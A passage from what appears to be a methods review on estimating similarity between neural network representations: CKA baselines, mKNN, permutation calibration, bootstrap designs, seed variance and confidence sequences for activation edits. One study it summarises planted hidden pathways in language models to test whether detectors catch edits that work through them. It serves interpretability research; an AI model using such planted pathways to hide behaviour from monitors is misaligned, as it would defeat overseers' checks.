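CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Dividing each product by n turns it into a table of covariances and leaves the ratio unchanged. The numerator therefore measures how strongly the units of one network vary with those of the other, and the denominator does the same within each network.

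Now let X and Y be independent noise, with d units each and a variance of 1 in every unit. The true covariances between the networks are all zero, but in a sample each has an average square of about 1/n. There are d² of them, so the numerator is about d²/n. Within a network, the d variances contribute about d and the chance covariances between different units again contribute about d²/n. The score is therefore

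CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d/(n + d).

With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, this is 0.80. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for networks of different widths that is close to 1/√((1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂)).

Real activations do not fill their dimensions evenly, and for them the same reasoning gives the same formula with the participation ratio in place of d. Two unrelated layers with 4,096 units but a participation ratio of 100 would score only about 0.09 with 1,024 inputs. For any dataset, the average CKA over all possible shufflings of the input pairing is exactly √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1), where P₁ and P₂ are the two layers' uncorrected participation ratios.

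Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN), the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, has a much lower baseline. If the networks are unrelated and k is 10, each of an input's neighbours in one network has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being its neighbour in the other, so the expected score is about 0.01. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, regardless of the networks' widths.

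A similarity score with a high baseline can be high even when the data are unrelated. Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brain activity as they looked at the same images. With magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was just as high after the researchers shuffled the recordings among the images. Debiased CKA, which averages about zero for unrelated data, showed no similarity with the magnetic recordings and a small positive similarity with fMRI scans.

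### Searching for the best pair of layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many studies compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. A network with 32 layers and one with 24 form 768 pairs. With 1,024 inputs, chance mKNN scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 around their average of 0.010, if the overlaps for different inputs are independent. The highest of 768 independent chance scores would be about 0.013. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so reporting the highest score raises the chance result by less than this, but the increase still grows with the number of layers.

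For CKA with this many inputs, differences in the layers' baselines matter more than random fluctuations. Suppose two unrelated networks both have layers with participation ratios from 50 to 300. The chance scores between their layers range from 0.05 to 0.23, and the best match would be between the layers with the highest participation ratios. A deeper network is more likely to contain a layer with a high ratio.

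Gröger and colleagues correct for the baseline and the search together:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs in the second network's activations, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Repeat the whole search over layers and keep the highest score.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. Sort T together with the shuffled results. With 500 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the critical value τ is the 476th smallest of the 501 values.
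6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

If T exceeds τ, it is among the 25 highest values, so its Monte Carlo p-value is at most 25/501, just under 0.05. The last step rescales the score so that the critical value becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, a CKA of 0.84 with a critical value of 0.80 becomes 0.20, and an mKNN of 0.16 with a critical value of 0.014 becomes 0.15.

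When a study reports the highest similarity across pairs of layers, the search for that maximum has to be repeated in every shuffle. In simulations with unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues found that the best score was still inflated if they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum. Applying the same shuffle to all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the method does not treat 768 overlapping comparisons as independent. It also takes little computation, because shuffling only rearranges relations that have already been calculated. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for CKA and 52 for mKNN.

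### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models.

More capable language models also tend to be wider, which raises the CKA expected by chance. If both models' representations are isotropic noise and the vision model has 1,024 units, widening the language model from 1,024 to 8,192 units raises the expected CKA on 1,024 inputs from 0.50 to 0.67.

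Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the captions to 12 language models and the images to 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs of models. They computed how each similarity score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibrating the score. The table lists debiased CKA as "unbiased CKA". Procrustes similarity measures how well one cloud of points fits the other after the best rotation.

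| Similarity score | Correlation with language ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on global geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks that shared a full geometry would also share neighbours.

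Network width does not explain all the results in the table. Unbiased CKA averages about zero for unrelated data at any width, yet its correlation also fell, from 0.65 to −0.01. The layer search may have caused this drop, or a few extreme inputs may have made the shuffled scores vary widely. Until someone separates these causes, the drop for ordinary CKA is not clear evidence that the earlier trend came from width.

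Gröger and colleagues also argue that even the distances between close neighbours differ from one network to another. They used a form of CKA that scores two points a distance r apart as exp(−r²/2σ²), and with σ = 0.1 most pairs of networks scored no higher than expected by chance. But at that setting, two points one unit apart score exp(−50), which is effectively zero. Unless many inputs lie within a few tenths of a unit of each other, nearly every entry in a network's table of scores is close to zero, except each input's score with itself. Two such tables look almost identical whatever the networks, which is consistent with the raw CKA scores being near 1. With so little to compare, the test could easily miss real agreement.

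### Relations or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replies that comparing CKA with mKNN mixes two questions. CKA is global and uses numerical distances or similarities, whereas mKNN is local and uses only the identities of neighbours. The paper therefore looks for a global score that does not use distances.

The similarity score uses each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. One can build the tree by going through all the links from shortest to longest and keeping each one that joins two groups not yet connected. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For unrelated networks, it would average 2/n, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

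On the same 204 pairs, the calibrated tree score generally rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with calibrated mKNN. You et al. conclude that networks converge on both local and global relations among inputs.

The evidence for the global part is weaker than this suggests. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Two networks' trees could therefore overlap substantially just because their nearest neighbours match, which would also explain the high correlation with mKNN. You et al. acknowledge that individual links need not be long. Scoring only the links between inputs that are not close neighbours would test global agreement better.

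They then added distances to both scores. They rescaled each network's distances to a common unit and weighted each shared link by exp(−|log(a/b)|/t), where a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks and t sets the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one network has a weight of 0.91 when t = 1, 0.39 when t = 0.1, and almost zero when t = 0.01.

| Tolerance t | Share of calibrated mKNN remaining | Share of calibrated tree score remaining |
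|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 5% |

A stricter rule lowers every weight, so some decline is inevitable. You et al. therefore also checked whether larger models still scored higher. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between model size and distance-weighted mKNN fell from 0.74 at t = 1 to 0.29 at the strictest setting, t = 0.0001, and the correlation for the tree score fell from 0.65 to 0.13. This supports their conclusion that convergence is weaker for distances than for relations.

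The figures also suggest that distances differ moderately between the networks. If every shared neighbour's distance differed by the same proportion, a remaining share of 86% at t = 1 would correspond to a difference of about 17%. Whether that is good agreement depends on how much neighbours' distances vary within each network.

The significance tests do not help answer this. Shuffling the inputs removes most of the shared neighbours, so two networks that share many neighbours can pass the test even if their distances are unrelated. All 204 pairs were still significant for mKNN at t = 0.001. A test of distances should keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only the distances among them.

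The choice of inputs also affects the evidence. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the rise in mKNN with language ability weakens as the collection grows from 1,024 images towards a million. With k = 10, the neighbours are the closest 1% of the smaller collection but only 0.001% of the larger one. Two networks may both place a photograph of a robin nearest to other birds but disagree about which robins look most alike. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the rival hypotheses rest on measures of different strength, and on different numbers of inputs and neighbours. Anyone who claims convergence should therefore state the score, the collection of inputs and the value of k.

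### What rejecting "no relationship" leaves open

All 204 pairs in Gröger and colleagues' study were significantly similar by both CKA and mKNN, and most had a p-value of 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. Significance therefore could not distinguish between the hypotheses. Two networks would also pass the test if they shared only a tendency to separate photographs from maps.

A significant score also doesn't show that training made the networks similar. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which two populations of units apply different random weights to the same inputs. With enough units, their true CKA is 1, because random weights roughly preserve the distances among the inputs and so give both populations the same geometry. Researchers therefore need a comparison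 with untrained networks before they can attribute similarity to learning.

Reference points also help readers judge how large a similarity score is. Herbst and colleagues find that separately trained vision and language models can be more similar than the two halves of models trained to align images and text, but they are still much less similar than two vision models or two language models. These comparisons are more informative than a p-value because they relate the score to known cases.

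The 204 pairs also provide less evidence than 204 independent pairs would, because they contain only 12 language models and a peculiarity of one model affects all 17 of its pairs. By the standard formula, CKA's correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.55 if the 204 pairs were independent. With 12 independent observations, the interval would run from −0.17 to 0.81, and the interval for mKNN's correlation of 0.84 would run from 0.51 to 0.95. Neither count is exactly right, so these intervals are rough, but they suggest considerable doubt about whether CKA has any trend after calibration. To compare the trends for CKA and mKNN, a researcher should resample whole language models and compute both correlations on each resample.

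You et al. account for this dependence when they test the weakening trend. They shuffle the sizes of the language models within each family and apply each new assignment to every pair that contains those models. The families have five, three and four members, which gives 5! × 3! × 4! = 17,280 assignments, and they compute all of them. Under this null distribution, the weakening between the loosest and strictest settings has a p-value of about 0.015 for language models at both local and global scales.

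The inputs may also be dependent, for example if a collection contains several pictures of each building. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or shuffling whole groups.

### Estimating the amount of similarity

A calibrated score has a meaningful zero, but it does not always estimate the CKA that an unlimited number of inputs would give. Suppose one network fills 4,096 dimensions evenly, the other fills 256 evenly, and their true CKA is 0.20. With 1,024 inputs, ordinary CKA would be about 0.48 and the average for shuffled data about 0.40. Rescaling gives (0.48 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.13, a third below the true value. If both networks filled 1,024 dimensions, the same procedure would recover 0.20. Calibration can therefore make a pair look less similar because one network's participation ratio is much larger than the other's, which could understate a real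 trend among language models of increasing width.

Debiased CKA avoids this problem. CKA is also the cosine between two n-by-n tables, each holding the inner products between one network's representations of the inputs. As with the participation ratio, the bias comes from the entries that pair an input with itself, so the debiased version leaves them out. It also adjusts for the subtraction of the column averages. Murphy and colleagues recommend using it with controls based on shuffled and random data. In the example above, it would average close to 0.20. It can be slightly negative for unrelated networks.

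Chun and colleagues also correct for recording only some of the units, as their estimator of the participation ratio does. Without this correction, debiased CKA underestimates the similarity between the full populations. If populations a and b have participation ratios γ and the researcher records Q units from each, the expected value is approximately

true CKA / √((1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)).

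Two perfectly aligned populations with participation ratios of 300 would score only 0.40 if 200 units were recorded from each. Chun and colleagues tested their correction on separate sets of electrodes in the same region of a monkey's visual cortex, where the true CKA should be 1. Their estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while conventional estimates were much lower. Between two monkeys, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 in an early visual region and 0.3 in a late one.

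Researchers comparing two trained networks can usually record every unit, so a claim about the particular layers they studied does not need this correction. The correction is relevant if the claim is about what the layers would represent with unlimited units, or if the researchers saved only a random subset of each layer's units.

Captions add noise because each describes only part of a scene, and different people describe the same scene differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) expresses linear CKA as the product of the similarity between the networks' average representations of each scene and a reliability factor for each kind of data. If the averages have a CKA of 0.6 and the reliability factors are 1 for images and 0.5 for captions, the raw score is 0.3. A language model that reacts less to a caption's wording would therefore have a higher raw score with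 the vision model without representing the scenes any better.

### Shape distances with limited samples

Procrustes similarity belongs to a family of measures called shape distances. It rotates one network's representations to align them with the other's. With few inputs and many dimensions, this rotation also fits the noise, so unrelated networks look similar.

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) studies how fast the error in estimated similarity shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In a worst-case example with N units and M inputs, where M is much larger than N, the usual estimate is too high by about 0.85 × √(N/M) on a scale from 0 to 1, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. With 4,096 units and 100,000 inputs, the error is 0.17, compared with a baseline of 0.04 for CKA.

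The sum of the singular values of the covariance matrix between the two networks is difficult to estimate. Singular values measure how strongly the networks vary together along matched directions. Pospisil and colleagues estimate sums of powers of the squared singular values, for which unbiased estimators exist, and combine them in a polynomial that approximates the square root. Adding terms to the polynomial improves the approximation but amplifies random error, so the researcher sets a limit on the bias and the method minimises the total error within that limit.

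The method also provides confidence intervals, which account for both random error and the largest possible bias. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals missed the true similarity only 2.3% of the time, so they are somewhat wider than necessary. On real data, they can be very wide. Pospisil and colleagues compared groups of 40 neurons in mouse visual cortex, using the neurons with the clearest responses. The intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 with 400 images, and still ran from roughly 0.25 to 0.75 with about 2,800.

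Artificial networks have less noise and can process far more images. Pospisil and colleagues found the true similarity between two image-recognition networks by using a very large sample. In small samples, the usual estimate was again too high, by an amount that depended on how quickly the variances along the principal axes fell off. Their estimator was closer on average but varied more. With artificial networks, the simplest remedy is often to run more inputs and check that the score stops changing.

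### Resampling inputs and networks

Repeated inputs distort bootstrap intervals for CKA, as they do for the participation ratio. For isotropic noise with 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, ordinary CKA rises from 0.80 in the original sample to about 0.89 in bootstrap samples, and debiased CKA rises from about 0 to about 0.80. Debiased CKA rises because debiasing leaves out each row's product with itself but not the products between copies of an input in different rows. To avoid this, the researcher can again leave out pairs of copies or draw subsamples without replacement.

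Subsampling is also safer for mKNN, but the score depends on the number of inputs even when the networks are related. If a researcher draws halves of 512 inputs, it makes sense to halve k, so that each neighbourhood covers about the same share of the collection. The interval then applies to collections of the original size with the original k.

A study has to resample both networks and inputs to generalise to new ones. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, solved the equivalent problem for brain studies, which sample both people and stimuli. They compare a model's table of distances between stimuli with the table from each person's brain, and estimate how much the result would vary with new people and new stimuli.

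The obvious approach is to resample people and stimuli at the same time. Schütt and colleagues show that this counts the measurement noise three times. Resampling people alone already includes the noise, resampling stimuli alone includes it too, and resampling both adds a third share. Their correction combines the variances from the three bootstraps:

corrected variance = 2 × (variance from people + variance from stimuli) − variance from both.

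Suppose that differences between people contribute a variance of 0.0004, differences between stimuli 0.0009 and noise 0.0003. The true total variance is 0.0016, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.040. Bootstrapping people alone gives 0.0004 + 0.0003 = 0.0007, and bootstrapping stimuli alone gives 0.0009 + 0.0003 = 0.0012. Bootstrapping both together counts the noise three times and gives 0.0004 + 0.0009 + 3 × 0.0003 = 0.0022, or a standard error of 0.047. The correction doubles the sum of the two separate estimates and subtracts the joint one, which gives 2 × (0.0007 + 0.0012) − 0.0022 = 0.0016. Schütt and colleagues also leave out any distance between two copies of the same stimulus. In their simulations, the corrected variance was closer to the truth than the uncorrected one.

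The same method applies to artificial networks, with separately trained networks in place of people and inputs in place of stimuli, if there are enough networks to resample. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, an earlier guide to the same kind of analysis, treats only the stimuli as random in an example with four people, because four are too few to support conclusions about people in general. Similarly, if a study compares only one pair of networks, its interval can account for variation across inputs but not across networks.

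## Variation across prompts, training runs and analysis choices

A researcher has to estimate how much a result varies across networks, sets of prompts and analyses before extending a claim beyond one of each.

### A variance breakdown

Suppose a researcher measures the cosine between two concept directions, after correcting for the sampling error that pulls cosines towards zero. The researcher has S networks that differ only in their training seeds, and gives all of them the same n inputs in the same T templates. The researcher also repeats the random parts of the analysis A times. If these sources of variation act independently, the variance of the average cosine is

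σ²(seed)/S + σ²(template)/T + σ²(input)/n + σ²(analysis)/A.

The table assumes standard deviations of 0.05 between training seeds, 0.04 between templates, 0.02 between analysis seeds and 0.4 for the contribution of one input. Variances are in units of 0.0001.

| Networks | Templates | Inputs | Analysis runs | Seed part | Template part | Input part | Analysis part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
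| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 25 | 16 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 20 | 10,000 | 1 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.026 |

Using a hundred times as many inputs lowers the standard error only from 0.078 to 0.067. With one network, the standard error would still be 0.05 even with unlimited inputs, templates and analysis runs, because S is the only sample size in the seed term.

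The formula leaves out interactions, such as when a template raises the cosine in one network and lowers it in another. Separating these from the seed part requires a crossed design, in which every network gets every template. Suppose the networks' averages over four templates have a variance of 0.0030, and the residual variance after subtracting network and template averages is 0.0020. The residual variance contributes 0.0020/4 = 0.0005 to the variance of the networks' averages, so the seed part is about 0.0025.

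*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026), a study of features learned from different people's neural recordings, includes a crossed analysis of this kind. The training seed accounted for 57% to 69% of the variance in its representational measures.

Deliberate analysis choices fit the formula less well than analysis seeds do, because they are not random draws and may change the estimand. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three methods to find a direction that predicts which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow: a difference of means, a version that adjusts for covariance, and logistic regression. All three predicted well, with peak accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. But the average absolute cosines between their directions were only 0.022, 0.069 and 0.296, compared with about 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Averaging the three directions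 would not estimate any particular quantity, so it is better to report the result for each method.

### Intervals from a few training runs

Suppose three networks with different training seeds have cosines of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.67. The mean is 0.62, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the standard error is 0.05/√3 = 0.029. With only three values, the standard deviation is very uncertain, so a 95% interval based on Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom extends 4.30 standard errors either way instead of about two. The interval is 0.62 ± 0.12, or 0.50 to 0.74.

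| Networks | Multiplier | 95% interval if the standard deviation is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | ±0.45 |
| 3 | 4.30 | ±0.12 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±0.06 |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.04 |

With three networks, the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give ±0.06, but such intervals contain the true mean only 81% of the time. The t-interval assumes that results are roughly normally distributed across training runs, and three runs are too few to check this. If all the networks share the same inputs and templates, the interval also omits the uncertainty from choosing them, since an unusual set of inputs may shift all three cosines together.

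Similarity scores between networks are not independent when the pairs share a network. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) trained small models with 30 seeds and computed CKA for all 435 pairs, but those pairs come from only 30 independent training runs. To account for this dependence, *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares the 45 pairs among ten networks, then repeats the analysis ten times, leaving out a different network each time. The ten results are close together because any two of them share eight networks. The jackknife formula therefore multiplies their standard deviation by (S − 1)/√S, where S is the number of networks, to get the standard error. For ten networks, this factor is 2.85.

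### A bootstrap with several levels

When a study varies several factors, a bootstrap can resample each of them:

1. Draw S networks with replacement from the S available.
2. Draw T templates with replacement.
3. Draw inputs with replacement, keeping related inputs together. Use the same templates and inputs for every network.
4. For each network drawn, pick one of its analysis runs at random.
5. Recompute the statistic in each network and take the average.
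6. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Sellam and colleagues proposed a version that resamples training seeds and test examples together. In step 3, the related inputs might be paraphrases or texts on the same topic. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) likewise keeps all texts on a topic in the same half when measuring split-half reliability.

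The bootstrap works poorly with very few networks. If only the training seed mattered in the example above, 1 in 27 resamples would consist of three copies of the network with the lowest cosine. This is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval would run from the lowest value to the highest, 0.57 to 0.67. Such an interval contains the median over all training runs only 75% of the time. With fewer than about ten networks, it is safer to bootstrap the templates and inputs with the networks fixed, add the resulting variance to the variance from the training seed, and use the t multiplier for the number of networks.

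Resampling several factors at once also counts measurement noise more than once, as Schütt and colleagues found when resampling both people and stimuli. This makes the interval somewhat too wide. Repeated inputs distort some statistics, such as CKA, so for these step 3 should draw subsamples without replacement.

### Instability in the methods

Results reported as stable across random seeds may not come from retrained models. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) measures the geometry of one transformer and one state-space model (a different architecture for processing text) with five seeds, each of which selects a different sample of about 500,000 tokens. On average across layers, three measures, including the share of variance along the first principal component, varied by 0.1% to 0.5% of their average value. This shows only that the samples of text were large enough to give stable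 estimates.

The most thorough study of instability concerns circuits, small sets of connections within a network that researchers think carry out a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested three language models on three tasks, including completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for the circuit in each resample.

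Méloux and colleagues compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across bootstrap resamples, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. It averaged 0.790 across new datasets from the same source and 0.799 across paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least 0.8 under the bootstrap. But a bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data from the same source. If the new datasets were about as large as the originals, the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 suggests that the repeated inputs in bootstrap resamples make circuits look less stable than they are.

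Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In one model, changing how the method combined scores and replaced activations produced a circuit of 10 connections. Only about three of these were also in the most typical circuit, which had 28. These results are a reason for caution about circuit discovery, but they don't show that directions or distances among representations are equally unstable.

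Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, studied sparse autoencoders, which do produce directions. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features had no match in any of the others.

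Agreement was higher for smaller dictionaries and for autoencoders that used an older method of keeping features sparse. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), dictionaries of 15 features matched at an average rate of 93% across five seeds. The network was the same in every run of both studies, so the angles and distances among its representations did not change. The disagreement between runs shows that the activations do not determine a unique set of directions for this method to find.

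Changing the hardware can also change a result, much as changing the analysis seed can. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models and tested whether detectors could identify activation edits that changed the answer through one of these pathways. They repeated one GPT-2 experiment with the same code and seed on a different graphics processor (GPU). Among successful edits, one detector's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, close to chance. The number of successful edits that depended on a planted pathway fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853.

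Liu and Chen attribute the change to steps such as optimising a direction, where tiny numerical differences can lead to different solutions. The AUCs over all edits, successful or not, changed by at most 0.05. This was a single comparison, and it tested detectors rather than geometry. Computing a difference of means involves no optimisation, so changing the GPU should hardly affect the result.

### Geometry across training runs

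Direct evidence about geometry requires several trained networks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest public collection for GPT-style models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differ in their random seed, which changes both the initial weights and the way documents are combined into training batches.

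Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and found similar results across seeds. They also measured the angles between the subspaces that the probes used at successive checkpoints within a run, and these angles fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training. Because the angles don't compare different runs, the study shows that networks trained with different seeds encode similar information and stabilize in similar ways, but not that they represent this information with the same geometry.

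The collection also shows why three runs may not be enough. Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in training loss and unusual accuracy, and a random sample of three of the ten would miss both 47% of the time.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine networks with 70 million parameters from this family. The rotations between their coordinate systems are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so a direction from one network has no meaning in another until a researcher aligns the two. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025), probes detected empathy almost perfectly within each of three language models, but their directions did not transfer between models, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.18. This failure is not evidence that the models have different geometries, because differently rotated coordinate systems could cause it on their own.

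CKA avoids this problem. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.899 between five training seeds of a language model trained on simple stories, using 243 sentences. Two networks with random weights scored 0.674. Shuffling the sentences would give about 0.1 for the trained networks, judging by their participation ratios. The trained networks therefore agree more than the architecture and inputs alone would explain, though the random-weight comparison uses only one pair.

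High overall similarity can hide differences in a particular structure. In *Context Staircase* (2026), small models that differed only in their random seed learned visibly different arrangements of token embeddings. Each arrangement matched a wave of a particular frequency, and that frequency varied across ten seeds, so an average arrangement would describe none of the networks. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) examined four training runs using two-dimensional plots of how tokens relate to the model's components. The overall shape recurred, but a group of tokens split off from the main body during training in only two of the runs.

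For structures that are either present or absent, the researcher should report how many networks have them. If a loop appears in three out of three networks, the training procedure might still produce it only 37% of the time, since the probability of three loops in a row would then be 0.37³, or about 0.05. If it appears in ten out of ten, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 74%.

*Logic Before Language* (2026) measures which layers of a network resemble each other and reports that these patterns correlate above 0.99 across three seeds. Two networks could share such a pattern without arranging any inputs in the same way. The runs also began with transformer blocks from an earlier stage of training, so they may differ less than runs trained from scratch.

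### Which properties should generalise

A claim that a finding holds in other models should specify what is supposed to be the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of correspondence between components of different models:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at the same stage of training.
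- Positional: they occupy the same layer or relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

Geometric claims mostly concern what Trott calls configurational correspondence between models. Trott holds that two models must at least share a function to have the same mechanism, and treats the other correspondences, including configurational ones, as additional evidence. The most promising candidates to generalise are components that track simple properties of token sequences and so directly help predict the next token.

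Trott tested two of the five kinds on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly all the networks. Their locations varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at roughly the same time correlate strongly, so these correlations are less impressive than they seem. Trott did not test the configurational kind, so the study provides no direct evidence about geometry.

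Most models have been trained only once, which makes it hard to test claims across training runs. Trott acknowledges this and adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models. This shortage of evidence does not make general claims any safer. Researchers can use collections of models trained with several seeds, and not every study needs to test every kind of correspondence.

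If a large model has been trained only once, the researcher can claim that the geometry exists in that model and give an interval that reflects variation across inputs and prompt templates. Repeating the analysis on small models trained with several seeds gives a rough estimate of the variation across seeds, but applying that estimate to the large model assumes that the variation is similar at both sizes.

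### Testing whether a network uses a geometry

Researchers test whether a network uses a loop or direction by editing the activations, as Engels and colleagues did with the circle of weekdays. Accurate prediction can't replace this test. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions in three model families, keeping the side effects of steering constant, and reports that the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that best steers the model.

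An edit can also succeed by using a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that swapping activations along it between two prompts changes the answer. They ran it on models with planted pathways that were inactive on ordinary prompts. For three of the four types of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successes in a task where the model chose "he" or "she" depended mainly on the planted pathways. An interval for the success rate would have soundly estimated how often the edit works, but it would not have shown how the model normally produces its answer.

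The planted pathways show that this can happen, but not how common it is. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard edits relied on units being active outside their normal range. The check can't rule out reliance on unusual combinations of normal values, because it detected at most 2.6% of successes through planted pathways that used such combinations.

### Intervals for the effect of an edit

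*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for experiments of this kind. The estimand is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and edits. For the circle of weekdays, the score could be 1 if the edited model gives the day the circle predicts, and 0 otherwise.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval that extends

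√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

either way. For 1,000 tests this is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043. If the edited model gives the predicted day in 820 of 1,000 tests, the interval runs from 0.777 to 0.863. The formula uses only the range of the scores, so it holds whatever their distribution. If the researcher tests 100 directions and reports the best, a Bonferroni correction widens the interval to ±0.064.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another opportunity for the interval to miss the true value. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

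A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the researcher checks the results. Asiaee builds a simple one by dividing the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes. Size n gets a share of 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 1. After 1,000 tests the interval is ±0.095, more than twice as wide as the interval for a sample size fixed in advance.

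Another method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, it simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler has reached 20 units. In experiments on circuits in GPT-2, the interval after 2,000 edits was about ±0.005 with this method, compared with ±0.070 with the simple sequence. To establish that one circuit restored at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on average, the betting method needed 102 tests, while the simple sequence needed 1,875.

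A researcher may also want to concentrate on edits that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this without changing the estimand, provided that some edits still come from the original distribution and the researcher gives less weight to those that the search over-represents. This can find failures sooner, but it can also increase the number of tests needed to confirm a high score, in one case from 64 to 131.

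The choice of edits can change a result by far more than the width of its interval. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two agreed on 99% of tests when each unit's value had a 10% chance of being swapped for one from another image, but on 69% when the chance was 50%.

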